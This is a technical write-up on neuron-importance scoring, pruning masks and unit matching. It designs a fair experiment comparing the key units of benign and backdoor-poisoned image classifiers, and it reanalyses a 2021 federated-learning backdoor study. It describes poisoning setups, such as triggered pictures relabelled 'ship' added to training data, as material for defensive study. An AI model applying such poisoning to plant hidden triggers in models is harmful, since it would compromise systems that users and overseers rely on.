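You and colleagues used the same scale to search for winning tickets early in training. Their algorithm has five steps:

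1. Give the network random starting weights and choose a pruning rate p.
2. Train the whole network for one epoch, which is one pass through the training data.
3. Rank the channels by scale. Write 0 in the mask for the share p with the smallest scales and 1 for the rest, without removing anything yet.
4. Measure the Hamming distance between this mask and the previous epoch's, normalised to lie between 0 and 1, and keep the last five distances.
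5. If all five are below 0.1, stop and remove the channels marked 0. Otherwise return to step 2.

The ticket keeps the weights it had when the search stopped, and training continues from there, whereas Frankle and Carbin reset their tickets to the original starting values.

The stopping rule allows sizeable changes between successive masks. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers. If the distance is the share of positions that differ, two successive masks can differ at up to 422 positions and still pass. Both masks remove the same number of channels, so up to 211 of the removed channels could be swapped for others. At p = 0.3 the mask removes 1,267 channels, so about a sixth of them could change from one epoch to the next.

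In experiments by You and colleagues, the masks of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 changed quickly for about 10 epochs, then slowly, and hardly at all after epoch 80 of 160. The learning rate also fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 80. Smaller training steps change the scales less, so this drop may explain some of the late stability.

The learning rate schedule also affects the quality of the tickets. You et al. drew tickets from a 101-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 at epoch 10, with half the channels removed. The retrained tickets reached 71.58 per cent accuracy when the search started with a learning rate of 0.1, and 69.68 per cent when it started at 0.01.

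Other researchers have kept the idea and changed the score or the network. *When to Prune?* also waits until the structure of the top-ranked subnetwork is stable. *Early-Bird Diffusion* lists graph neural networks among the later applications. *OrthoReg* (2020) calls the scales heuristic and argues that a search that prunes only once needs a reliable estimate of the importance of whole groups of filters. Its tickets retrained to higher accuracy, but this may not be due to a better ranking, because the method also trains the filters to be orthonormal (of equal length and uncorrelated directions), which makes pruned networks easier to train.

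Yin and colleagues do not name the score they used to make their masks. They use early-bird tickets, batch normalisation and channel pruning, and follow the training settings of You and colleagues, so the score was almost certainly the batch-normalisation scale. Anyone repeating the experiment would also need to know whether they used the slimming penalty, because it affects how clearly the channels separate. The published pseudocode for the search lists only ordinary training in step 2.

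### What a mask establishes

A 1 in the mask means the channel's scale was above the cut-off when the search stopped. Showing that accuracy depends on the channel would require disabling it and measuring the drop in accuracy.

Retraining a pruned network to high accuracy is not a substitute for that test. Liu, Sun and colleagues showed with VGG-16 that a pruned network can do as well when trained from new random weights as from the weights that survived pruning. With new weights, the channels within a layer are interchangeable, so the mask determines only how many channels each layer has.

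Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested network slimming, which itself determines how many channels each layer keeps. Across ten combinations of network, dataset and pruning rate, pruned networks trained from new weights did better than fine-tuned ones in eight, when their training used about as much total computation as the original network's. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 with 70 per cent of its channels removed reached 93.60 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning and 93.81 per cent when trained from new weights. It reached 93.30 per cent when trained from new weights for no more epochs than the original network.

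VGG networks with the layer sizes that slimming found were as accurate as those with an equal share of units removed from every layer, and had a fifth as many parameters. For ResNets and DenseNets, the layer sizes from slimming were often no better than removing equal shares.

The layer sizes were also very consistent across runs. Liu, Sun and colleagues pruned 60 per cent of the channels of VGG-16 in five runs. The fourth layer kept all 128 of its channels every time, while the eleventh kept about 48 of 512. A channel in the fourth layer would therefore count as key in every run because of its layer, whatever it had learned to detect.

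Several other experiments also found that keeping the surviving weights helps little once a network is retrained. *Out-of-the-box channel pruned networks* (2020) removed the same share of channels from each layer, chosen at random. Training from new weights was always at least as good as continuing from the old ones. In *VACL* (2019), pruned ResNets with 50 and 101 layers differed in accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points between training from new weights and continuing from the old ones.

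Pruning a trained network sometimes gives better results than training the smaller network from new weights. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports this for its own method and several other recent ones, especially when they adjust weights and masks together during training. Liu, Sun and colleagues also found it when they pruned individual weights. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60 per cent of its weights removed reached 76.09 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning, but at most 74.91 per cent when trained from new weights.

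You and colleagues ran the same check on early-bird tickets:

| Network and dataset | Pruning rate | Kept weights (%) | New random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.39 | 93.11 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 93.26 | 93.23 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 92.71 | 92.71 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 71.28 | 69.66 |

They conclude that keeping the weights helps. That holds for the harder dataset at p = 0.5, but on CIFAR-10 the advantage is at most 0.28 points and disappears at p = 0.7. The key-neuron study also includes VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

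Yin and colleagues retrained their backdoored tickets on clean data before measuring clean accuracy. At p = 0.7, a VGG-16 ticket from a backdoored network reached 92.34 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 92.60 for a ticket from a clean network. The backdoored ticket can therefore still learn the task. But a network of the same shape does about as well when trained from new random weights, so this result doesn't establish whether the backdoored network relied on the channels in the mask before it was pruned.

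This does not prove that the kept channels were unimportant, because a network that depended on a channel can learn a replacement during retraining.

### Activation times gradient

A gradient can estimate the effect of removing a unit without removing it. Let a be the unit's output for one image and f the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The derivative ∂f/∂a is the rate at which f changes when a changes slightly. If f were a straight line in a, setting a to zero would lower f by exactly a times that rate. For a real network this is an approximation, the first-order term of a Taylor series:

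f(a) − f(0) ≈ a · ∂f/∂a.

For a channel, the experimenter sums the products over all window positions. To estimate the effect of replacing the output with its mean ā, the experimenter uses (a − ā) instead of a.

This estimate is fast to compute because one forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every unit in the network. Ablating the 4,224 channels of VGG-16 one at a time takes 4,224 forward passes for each image. In *BDefects4NN*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) rank neurons by the absolute value of the estimate. They built 1,654 networks with backdoors planted in known neurons, and used the ranking to spread those neurons over the more and less important parts of each layer.

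The estimate fails where the network's response is curved. Suppose f = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and a = 6. Removing the unit lowers f from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, but the curve is almost flat at a = 6, so the estimate is only 0.015. Networks often give their answers probabilities near 1 on easy images, so this error can affect much of a test set.

The estimate can also be too large. Suppose a later unit outputs a − 9 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If a is 10, removing a lowers the output by 1, but the estimated drop is 10.

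Accuracy cannot serve as f because it changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Experimenters have to use a smooth quantity instead, such as the loss or the correct class's probability, but a unit can shift these on many images without changing any predictions. If a unit helps on some images and harms on others, its signed estimates may cancel out when averaged, while averaging their absolute values makes the unit look important even if overall accuracy would stay the same without it.

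### Neuron conductance

Neuron conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2018, reduces the problem of flat curves by taking gradients at many points. The experimenter starts with a neutral image, such as a black one, and changes it gradually into the real image. Let α run from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The unit's conductance is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂a) · (da/dα) dα.

The method multiplies the change in the unit's output at each small step by the current gradient, then adds up the products. In the curved example above, if a rises from 0 to 6 over these steps, the sum is 0.498, which is the true effect of removing the unit.

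Conductance can also give credit to units that duplicate each other. Take f = min(1, a + b), where a and b rise together from 0 to 1. When both reach 1, removing either one leaves f unchanged, and the gradient is zero. But f rises during the first half of the path, and both units contribute equally to that rise, so each gets a conductance of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods can disagree in larger networks, because conductance follows one path on which all the units change together, while the Shapley value averages over many combinations of working and disabled units.

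In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley and conductance rankings by removing the top-ranked filters. Inception-v3's accuracy fell to chance after they removed about 30 filters from the top of the Shapley ranking, or about twice as many from the top of the conductance ranking. Removing 10 class-specific filters chosen by conductance reduced recognition of carousels to 64 per cent, and removing 20 reduced it to 40 per cent. With filters chosen by Shapley value, the figures were 20 and 8 per cent.

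Conductance was also less precise for removing an unwanted behaviour. Making the adversarial attack equally ineffective took 20 removals with conductance and 16 with Shapley values, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 53.2 per cent with conductance, compared with 67 per cent with Shapley values. In the face classifier, removing 105 filters by conductance raised average accuracy on the balanced set of faces from 84.9 to 88.7 per cent. The Shapley ranking raised it to 91.7 per cent with many fewer removals.

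The test somewhat favours the Shapley value, which averages the effects of removing units. In the overall ranking of Inception-v3, conductance also had less data: it used 100 images, while the Shapley value used random batches from a pool of 25,000. But both methods used 25 images for carousels, and the gap there was still large.

In these experiments, computing conductance took 19 hours, almost as long as the 21 hours for Shapley values on the same cluster. Ghorbani and Zou calculated conductance separately for each filter, but the formula needs only each unit's output and gradient at every step, and one backward pass can compute the gradients for all units. With their 100 images and 50 steps per image, the whole network would need 5,000 forward and backward passes.

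### Where to draw the line

Each of these scores ranks the units, but the experimenter still has to decide how many to call key. "Key" can mean that the network fails without these few units, as with 30 of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 (0.17 per cent). It can also mean only that a channel is not in the bottom 30 per cent, as with the 2,957 channels that a mask of VGG-16 keeps at p = 0.3.

The two meanings of "key" can give very different numbers for the same network. The SqueezeNet that Ghorbani and Zou trained with dropout needed the top 1 per cent of its filters, but it could lose almost half of them from the bottom of the ranking. The proportion of key filters is therefore either 1 per cent or about half, depending on which meaning is used.

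The accuracy lost at a given pruning rate also varies across networks and datasets. At p = 0.3, the clean VGG-16 of Yin and colleagues lost 0.03 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 after retraining, while a ResNet-18 that You and colleagues trained on ImageNet lost 1.29 points.

Yin and colleagues varied the cut-off by raising the clean network's pruning rate step by step, so that only its higher-ranked channels remained. At each step, they checked what share of the remaining channels were also in a backdoored network's mask at a given pruning rate. The share rose as fewer channels remained. This is better evidence than agreement at p = 0.3 alone, because it concerns the top of the ranking. But the channels are still ranked by scale, and they report no experiment in which they disabled the shared channels.

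A removal test would relate the cut-off to accuracy. The experimenter could disable channels from the top of the ranking down, without retraining, and record how many it takes to lower accuracy by a set amount, say 10 points. If disabling the same number of random channels from the same layers lowers accuracy as much, the ranking has not found the key units. Gradients can shorten the list of candidates for this test, and the Shapley value is worth computing mainly when duplicates are likely.

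| Method | Data needed | Passes needed | Interactions between units | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter norm | None | None | Not counted | For a quick first ranking within one layer, preferably without batch normalisation |
| Batch-normalisation scale | None after training | None after training | Not counted | For networks trained with the slimming penalty |
| Early-bird mask | Training images | Training until the masks settle, often 10 to 20 epochs | Not counted | To repeat the key-neuron study |
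| Activation times gradient | A sample of labelled images | One forward and one backward per image, for all units | Not counted | To choose candidates for ablation in a large network |
| Neuron conductance | Labelled images and a neutral starting image | About 50 forward and 50 backward per image | Partly, along one path | When the network is nearly certain of most answers |
| Single-unit ablation | Held-out labelled images | One forward per image for each unit | Not counted | To confirm that accuracy depends on a unit |
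| Shapley value | Labelled images, with others held out for testing | Millions of forward passes for Inception-v3 | Counted, except in subnetworks too damaged to work | For a final ranking when units may duplicate each other |

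## Designing a fair comparison of benign and backdoored training

If a network trained on clean data and one trained with a backdoor have different key units, the backdoor may be the cause, but a fair comparison has to rule out two other explanations. Units that do the same job may have ended up at different positions in the two networks. The networks may also have learned different units for reasons unrelated to the trigger, as two benign networks often do.

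### Why unit 17 need not correspond to unit 17

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. The first unit computes ReLU(2x), the second computes ReLU(1 − x), and the output is 3 times the first plus 5 times the second. If the units are exchanged, the first computes ReLU(1 − x), the second computes ReLU(2x), and the output is 5 times the first plus 3 times the second. The output is the same for every x, so the training data favours neither order.

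This is true of any hidden layer. Let W be the weights into the layer, b its biases and V the weights leading out of it. A permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, reorders the units:

W′ = PW, b′ = Pb, V′ = VPᵀ.

The ReLU acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ in the next layer undoes the reordering. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) notes that the channels of convolutional networks can be reordered in the same way. With batch normalisation, a channel's scale, shift and stored statistics have to move with it.

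A layer of n units has n! possible orders. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the total for VGG-16 at about 10 to the power of 35,160. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to place the same feature at the same position. If unit 17 is key in one network and unit 203 is key in the other, the two units may still perform the same function.

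### Matching units

One way to find corresponding units is to show both networks the same images and correlate the outputs. For unit i in network A, with output a, and unit j in network B, with output b, the correlation is

c(i, j) = E[(a − μₐ)(b − μ_b)] / (σₐσ_b),

where μ and σ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. For channels, the average runs over window positions as well as images. Correlation ignores scale, so a channel still matches a copy of itself with outputs twice as large.

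The researcher then uses the correlations to pair units in A with units in B. Suppose A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Matching each unit in A to its most correlated unit in B would assign B1 to both. A one-to-one matching can use B1 only once, and pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives the largest total correlation, 1.6. Standard algorithms solve this assignment problem quickly even for large layers.

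In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used both kinds of pairing on four networks similar to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet from different random weights. All four reached 58.6 to 58.9 per cent accuracy. Many units had nearly perfect counterparts in another network, but others had none. In the first layer, the correlation between a unit and its best partner ranged from almost 1 down to about 0.3. Average correlations were highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth.

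Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one has six filters for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. A poor match therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a key unit has lost its role, so researchers should report the correlation of each pair along with the pairing.

Clean images are the right choice for comparing the units that clean accuracy depends on, even when one network has a backdoor. However, a unit that responds only to the trigger outputs a constant on clean images, so its standard deviation is zero and its correlation with any other unit is undefined. The researcher should list such units separately rather than force them into pairs.

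The alternative is to match units by their weights. The procedure of Ainsworth and colleagues uses no images:

1. Start with the units of network B in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer. For each unit in A and each unit in B, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights and add up the products.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the largest total and reorder B's layer accordingly.
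4. Do the same for the other layers in random order, and repeat until no layer changes.

The best order for each layer depends on the order of its neighbours, because reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next. The procedure takes seconds to minutes but may not find the best overall order, which is NP-hard to find in networks with more than two layers of weights. Matching by activations avoids this difficulty because it treats each layer independently.

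Ainsworth and colleagues tested their matches by averaging the weights of the two networks in varying proportions. If the matched units do similar things, a network halfway between the two should still work. Otherwise, averaging blends unrelated filters and the loss rises. The size of this rise is called the barrier, and two networks with no barrier between them are linearly mode connected.

After weight matching, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width still had a barrier on CIFAR-10. The barrier shrank as the networks became wider, and disappeared for large ResNets. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their algorithms miss good permutations in narrower networks, or the networks are related in some way other than by permutation. For a VGG-16 of ordinary size, low overlap after matching could therefore result from poor matching or from different key units. The researcher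 can allow for this by matching pairs of benign networks in the same way.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

Because Yin and colleagues fixed all their seeds, their networks started with the same numbering of units. However, a seed fixes only the sequence of random numbers, and the effect of those numbers depends on the data.

Yin and colleagues trained with batches of 256 pictures and added the poisoned pictures to the full clean dataset. One pass through 50,000 clean pictures takes 196 training steps. Adding 2,500 poisoned pictures raises this to 206, for a total of 1,600 extra steps over 160 passes. Shuffling the longer list with the same seed also gives a different order, so the two networks train on different pictures from the first batch on, and random crops and flips are applied to different pictures.

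Much smaller differences are enough to make two training runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice, changing one starting weight between runs by the smallest amount a 32-bit number can record. After three passes through the data, the accuracies were 41.27 and 30.85 per cent. By the end both were about 90 per cent, so final accuracy barely reflected the divergence.

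Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks for each of several sources of randomness, holding the others fixed. Whether they varied the starting weights, the data order or the augmentation, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6 or 10.7 per cent of test images on average. Pairs disagreed on 10.5 per cent when the only variation came from cuDNN, a software library that runs some operations slightly unpredictably to save time. No seed controls this variation, but users can switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15 per cent.

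Averaging two networks' weights gives some evidence of whether their unit positions still correspond, which their disagreement over images does not. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training them with different data orders and augmentation. They measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two sets of weights. If the highest error exceeded the average error of the two finished networks by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable from step k. They repeated this with three sets of starting weights and three data orders for each.

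With k = 0, only a small digit classifier was stable. In the larger networks, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. Stability came later:

| Network and dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% | About 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% | About 25% | 8.3% |
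| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |

Copies made later also have less time to diverge, which might explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving every pair of copies a full-length training run, and the results were indistinguishable from the original ones.

These numbers depend on the training settings. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024), VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights but with different data orders end up linearly connected under one training setup but not under another.

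A network can also be stable in this sense without keeping the same key units. When Frankle and colleagues split VGG-16 at step 1,000, the distance between the trained copies was more than half the distance the network travelled during its whole training, which is far enough that channels could change rank. The copies disagreed on about as many test images whether they split early or late. This helps explain why Summers and Dinneen found that accuracy varied nearly as much when randomness began at epoch 50 of 500 as when it began at the start.

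Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training and then disturbed one of two identical networks once. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start created a barrier. The same disturbance had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. A longer warm-up (a period in which the learning rate rises gradually) and a wider, shallower network made training more stable, but together they did not remove the early instability.

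Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of the disturbed network by weight matching, but the barrier remained as high as before. They conclude that the two networks had probably learned different functions rather than the same units in a different order, though a better matching algorithm could change that conclusion.

Poisoning is a far larger disturbance than changing one weight. With 2,500 poisoned pictures among 52,500, a batch of 256 contains about 12 of them on average, from the start of training. Some difference in key units is therefore likely even if the trigger itself has no effect on them. To measure the trigger's effect, the researcher needs benign networks whose training data differ by a similar amount.

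### The runs to compare

The fairest design changes as little as possible between runs. The researcher can make a list of 52,500 positions, with the original images in the first 50,000 and copies of 2,500 of them in the rest. Every run keeps the same list length, the same shuffled order of positions, and the same crops and flips at each position. Only the contents of the last 2,500 positions change. Every run then has the same number of training steps, and the added images don't alter the order of the others.

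The first network in the table is the reference, and the last column gives what a comparison with it isolates.

| Run | The 2,500 added pictures | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Unaltered copies with correct labels | – |
| Exact rerun | The same | Nothing about backdoors; it checks that training is repeatable |
| Other clean copies | Copies of 2,500 different pictures, with correct labels | The effect of any harmless change to the same number of places |
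| Wrong labels | The reference's copies without the trigger, all labelled "ship" | The effect of wrong labels and a larger "ship" class |
| Trigger only | The reference's copies with the trigger and correct labels | The effect of the altered pixels |
| Backdoor | The reference's copies with the trigger, all labelled "ship" | The effect of the whole attack |
| Other data order | The same as the reference, shuffled with another seed | The effect of data order |

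The exact rerun has to agree with the reference on 100 per cent of units. A lower figure would mean that some source of randomness is still active, since Kwok and colleagues confirmed that networks trained without randomness or disturbance came out identical. A backdoored network should not be judged against this 100 per cent standard, although an exact rerun was the only benign comparison that Yin and colleagues made on the full dataset.

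The run with other clean copies is a better baseline than the exact rerun. If the reference network shares 70 per cent of its key units with the network from that run and 68 per cent with the backdoored one, the backdoor accounts for about 2 points of the 32-point fall from full overlap, and ordinary instability accounts for the other 30. If the figures were 95 and 68 per cent, the backdoor would account for 27 points. A researcher who had only the exact rerun, which shares all the reference's key units, would see a fall from 100 to 68 per cent in both cases.

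The control with unaltered copies also gives both networks the same number of pictures and training steps. Otherwise, we could not tell whether the backdoor or the backdoored network's longer training had changed its units. If an attack replaces pictures instead of adding them, the training set stays at 50,000 pictures and needs no extra copies.

The wrong-label run needs careful interpretation because each added picture also appears in the list with its correct label. The backdoored network can use the trigger to tell the two versions apart. The wrong-label network has no trigger, so it has to make some errors or memorise small differences between crops. This conflict may change the key units more than the backdoor does. If the two networks depart from the reference by the same amount, the labels alone could explain the result. If the wrong-label network departs further, the comparison cannot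 separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the labels, because only the wrong-label run contains the conflict.

A single backdoored network could be unusual by chance, so the researcher should train several, first varying which pictures are poisoned and then varying the trigger and target class. If backdoored networks resemble each other no more than they resemble benign ones, there is little evidence that the backdoor changes the key units consistently. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, averaged their results over five random runs when they tested defences against six attacks on a ResNet-18.

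Repeating the whole set with new starting weights is more informative than adding networks to one set, since all the networks in a set share the same starting weights. For each set, the researcher subtracts the overlap with the backdoored network from the overlap with the other clean network. If the backdoor had no effect, five such differences would all have the same sign by chance one time in 16, and ten would one time in 512.

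### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

All the runs so far train on poisoned data from the first step. An attacker can also take a trained benign network and fine-tune it on poisoned data. The fine-tuned network starts with the benign network's filters in the same positions, so we should expect far more overlap between their key neurons.

Fine-tuning may end before the ranking changes much. Suppose a channel is key if its batch-normalisation scale is in the top 70 per cent, and fine-tuning changes no scale by more than 0.02. The cut-off can then move by at most 0.02, so a channel whose scale began more than 0.04 from the cut-off cannot cross it. With a small enough learning rate, the overlap would be close to 100 per cent whatever the new data contained.

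Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually much more stable than training from scratch. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, made two copies, disturbed the weights of one, and fine-tuned both on CIFAR-10. When the copies came from late in the original training, disturbances of up to 1 per cent of the starting weights' scale produced no measurable barrier. Training the same network from random weights produced large barriers. The weights of the fine-tuned copies still drifted apart, by almost the same distance whether the disturbance was 0.001 or 0.1 per cent.

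Longer training before fine-tuning does not always help. The most heavily trained version of the language model BERT had the highest barriers on two of the tasks, and Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern in OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters. Their experiments support the expectation that positions survive fine-tuning in image classifiers. However, they did not include backdoors or rank units by importance, so they do not show how many key units would stay key.

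If the backdoor is added by fine-tuning a copy of a parent model, the benign control should be a second copy, fine-tuned on clean data for the same number of steps at the same learning rate. Without this control, the researcher might attribute to the backdoor a change that any further training would cause. Comparing both copies with the parent shows how much each kind of training changed the key units.

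Training from scratch tests whether a network that learns the task and the backdoor together comes to depend on the same units as a benign one. Fine-tuning tests whether adding a backdoor to a trained network changes which units it depends on. Yin and colleagues' claim is about networks poisoned from the start, so high overlap after fine-tuning would only weakly support it.

A compromise is to train one network on clean data until it becomes stable, then split it into two copies and poison the training data of one. For VGG-16, the split could come after the first 1.5 per cent of training if the settings resemble those of Frankle and colleagues. The copies would share their early training and still have most of their training steps left, although test error at that point is already much closer to its final level than to chance.

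### A protocol

1. Before training, choose the network, the trigger, the target class, the test for key units and the cut-off. Set aside clean pictures for matching units and others for measuring accuracy.
2. Build the list of 52,500 places and fix the starting weights, the order of places, and the crops and flips.
3. Switch off unpredictable GPU operations and train the reference twice. If the final weights differ at all, find the cause before continuing.
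4. Train the other networks in the table for the same number of steps, with the same learning rates, dropout and weight penalties. Add at least two more backdoored networks with different poisoned pictures.
5. Measure clean accuracy and attack success rate in every network. A comparison is useful only if the backdoor works in the backdoored networks and is absent from the others.
6. Rank the units of all networks at the same training step. An early-bird search may stop at different times in different runs, which would mix the effect of the backdoor with that of training time.
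7. Compare key units by position. Then match the units one to one within each layer, using clean pictures and ignoring the rankings, and compare again. If overlap is low by position but high after matching, the units have probably moved.
8. Subtract the reference's overlap with each backdoored network from its overlap with the network trained on other clean copies. Do the same for the wrong-label and trigger-only networks.
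9. Repeat steps 2 to 8 with at least five sets of starting weights, preferably ten, and publish the result for each set as well as the average.
10. To study fine-tuning, start every run from the same finished benign network, use the same controls, and report the results separately.

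## Measuring how many key units the two models share

Two networks that start from the same weights have the same numbering of units, so a researcher can count the matches between their pruning masks. Yin and colleagues did this in 2021 and reported a percentage, called similarity, for each pair of masks. What we can conclude about shared key units from this percentage depends on which matches it counts and how high it would be for two unrelated masks.

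### The 2021 experiment

The study is about federated learning, in which many client devices train a model on their own private data and send the results to a central server that combines them. Clients such as phones have little computing power, so engineers prune the model to reduce the computing and bandwidth it needs. A malicious client can plant a backdoor in the shared model by poisoning its own data. Yin and colleagues tested whether pruned models are open to this attack and concluded that lottery tickets are as vulnerable as the unpruned networks.

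To compare key neurons, Yin and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on the complete CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets. They trained each network on clean data and on data with 5 per cent poisoned pictures, with one of two patches as the trigger. From each training run they drew early-bird tickets that left out 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the channels. These settings allow 24 combinations of network, dataset, trigger and pruning rate. They fixed all random seeds.

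Clean accuracy hardly fell, with a gap of 0.26 percentage points between the benign and backdoored VGG-16 tickets for CIFAR-10 at p = 0.7.

The benign half of that comparison has an odd history. Yin and colleagues give six accuracies for pruned benign VGG-16 networks, and all six are the same, to the second decimal, as figures that You and colleagues had published for one variant of their early-bird method:

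| Dataset | Benign accuracy in both papers (%) | Pruning rate in the 2021 study | Pruning rate in the early-bird paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.60 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.34 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.53 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.91 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The figures were probably copied from the earlier paper, since two separate sets of training runs would almost never produce six identical results. If so, the benign networks in the accuracy comparison are not matched counterparts of the backdoored ones. You et al. trained that variant with 8-bit numbers to save energy, and on CIFAR-100 they had removed fewer channels than the 2021 study states. A backdoored CIFAR-100 ticket with 70 per cent of its channels removed would then be compared with a benign one with only half removed, which would make the backdoor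 look more harmful to accuracy than it was.

The error doesn't undermine the broad finding that clean accuracy survives. With ordinary 32-bit numbers, the benign CIFAR-10 ticket of You and colleagues reached 92.71 per cent at p = 0.7, still only 0.37 points above the backdoored one. The error doesn't affect the mask comparison either, because Yin and colleagues had to draw their own benign masks for it.

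For the first trigger on CIFAR-10 at p = 0.7, the reported similarity between the benign and backdoored masks is 77.37 per cent for VGG-16 and 58.25 per cent for ResNet-18. Both are above half, which seems to fit the claim that most key neurons stay the same.

### Three measures of overlap

Suppose a layer has ten channels and p = 0.7, so each mask keeps three. The benign network keeps channels 1, 2 and 3, and the backdoored network keeps channels 3, 4 and 5. They share one key channel out of three. But both masks also remove channels 6 to 10, so they match at six positions out of ten.

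Let a be the number of channels that both masks keep, b the number that only the benign mask keeps, c the number that only the backdoored mask keeps, and d the number that both remove. With N = a + b + c + d channels in total, three common measures are:

- Mask agreement, A = (a + d)/N. It is 60 per cent in the example.
- The Jaccard index, J = a/(a + b + c), the shared channels as a share of all the channels that at least one mask keeps. It is 20 per cent in the example.
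- Containment, C = a/(a + b), the share of the benign network's key channels that are also key in the backdoored one. It is 33 per cent in the example.

Containment is the right measure for the claim that "most key neurons survive", which means that C is above 50 per cent. Agreement also counts channels that neither network needs, and these are the majority at high pruning rates.

When both masks have the same pruning rate, one measure can be calculated from another. Each mask keeps (1 − p)N channels, so b and c are both equal to (1 − p)N − a. The masks disagree at b + c positions, which gives

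1 − A = 2(1 − p)(1 − C),

and therefore

C = 1 − (1 − A)/(2(1 − p)).

The Jaccard index follows as J = C/(2 − C).

For the same agreement, containment therefore varies with p. An agreement of 77.37 per cent corresponds to a containment of 84 per cent at p = 0.3, 77 per cent at p = 0.5 and 62 per cent at p = 0.7.

At p = 0.3, the claim that most key neurons survive is true by arithmetic. Each mask keeps 70 per cent of the channels, so the two masks must share at least 40 per cent of all channels. Containment is therefore at least 40/70, or 57 per cent. The claim could be false only at higher pruning rates.

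### What unrelated masks would share

Imagine that the backdoored network picks its key channels at random, without regard to the benign network's choice. A given channel is then kept by both with probability (1 − p)² and removed by both with probability p². The expected agreement is

A₀ = p² + (1 − p)²,

and the expected containment is C₀ = 1 − p, since a random mask picks up the same share of the benign key channels as of any others.

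| Pruning rate | Chance agreement (%) | Chance containment (%) | Chance Jaccard index (%) | Lowest possible containment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 58 | 70 | 54 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 30 | 18 | 0 |

With thousands of channels, random masks usually give values close to these averages. The standard deviation of the agreement is about 2p(1 − p)/√N, which is 0.65 percentage points for the 4,224 channels of VGG-16 at p = 0.7.

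To compare results at different pruning rates, it helps to express an overlap as a share of the distance between chance and a perfect match:

E = (C − C₀)/(1 − C₀).

E is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 for identical ones. E is the same whether it is calculated from agreement or containment, because 1 − A is always 2(1 − p) times 1 − C and the factor cancels out. Statisticians call E Cohen's kappa and use it to measure how much two people sorting the same items agree beyond chance.

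### The two networks at p = 0.7

Yin and colleagues do not report containment or a chance level. If their similarity is mask agreement, the formulas above turn their two figures for the first trigger on CIFAR-10 into the following:

| Measure | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | Chance, ignoring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, as published (%) | 77.37 | 58.25 | 58.00 |
| Containment, converted (%) | 62.3 | 30.4 | 30.0 |
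| Jaccard index, converted (%) | 45.2 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| E, converted | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0 |

In VGG-16, each mask keeps 1,267 channels. The two masks share about 789 of them, compared with 380 expected from random choice. So most of the benign network's key channels are also key in the backdoored one, and the overlap is far too large to be due to chance.

In ResNet-18, the two masks overlap about as much as they would by chance. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 channels with batch normalisation, and each mask keeps 1,440 of them (30 per cent). If the masks cover all 4,800, they share about 438 key channels, compared with 432 expected by chance. About 70 per cent of the benign network's key channels are then not key in the backdoored network. On this reading, the claim that most key neurons survive is false for ResNet-18 in this setting, and the published figure of 58 per cent looked favourable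 only because both masks remove so many channels.

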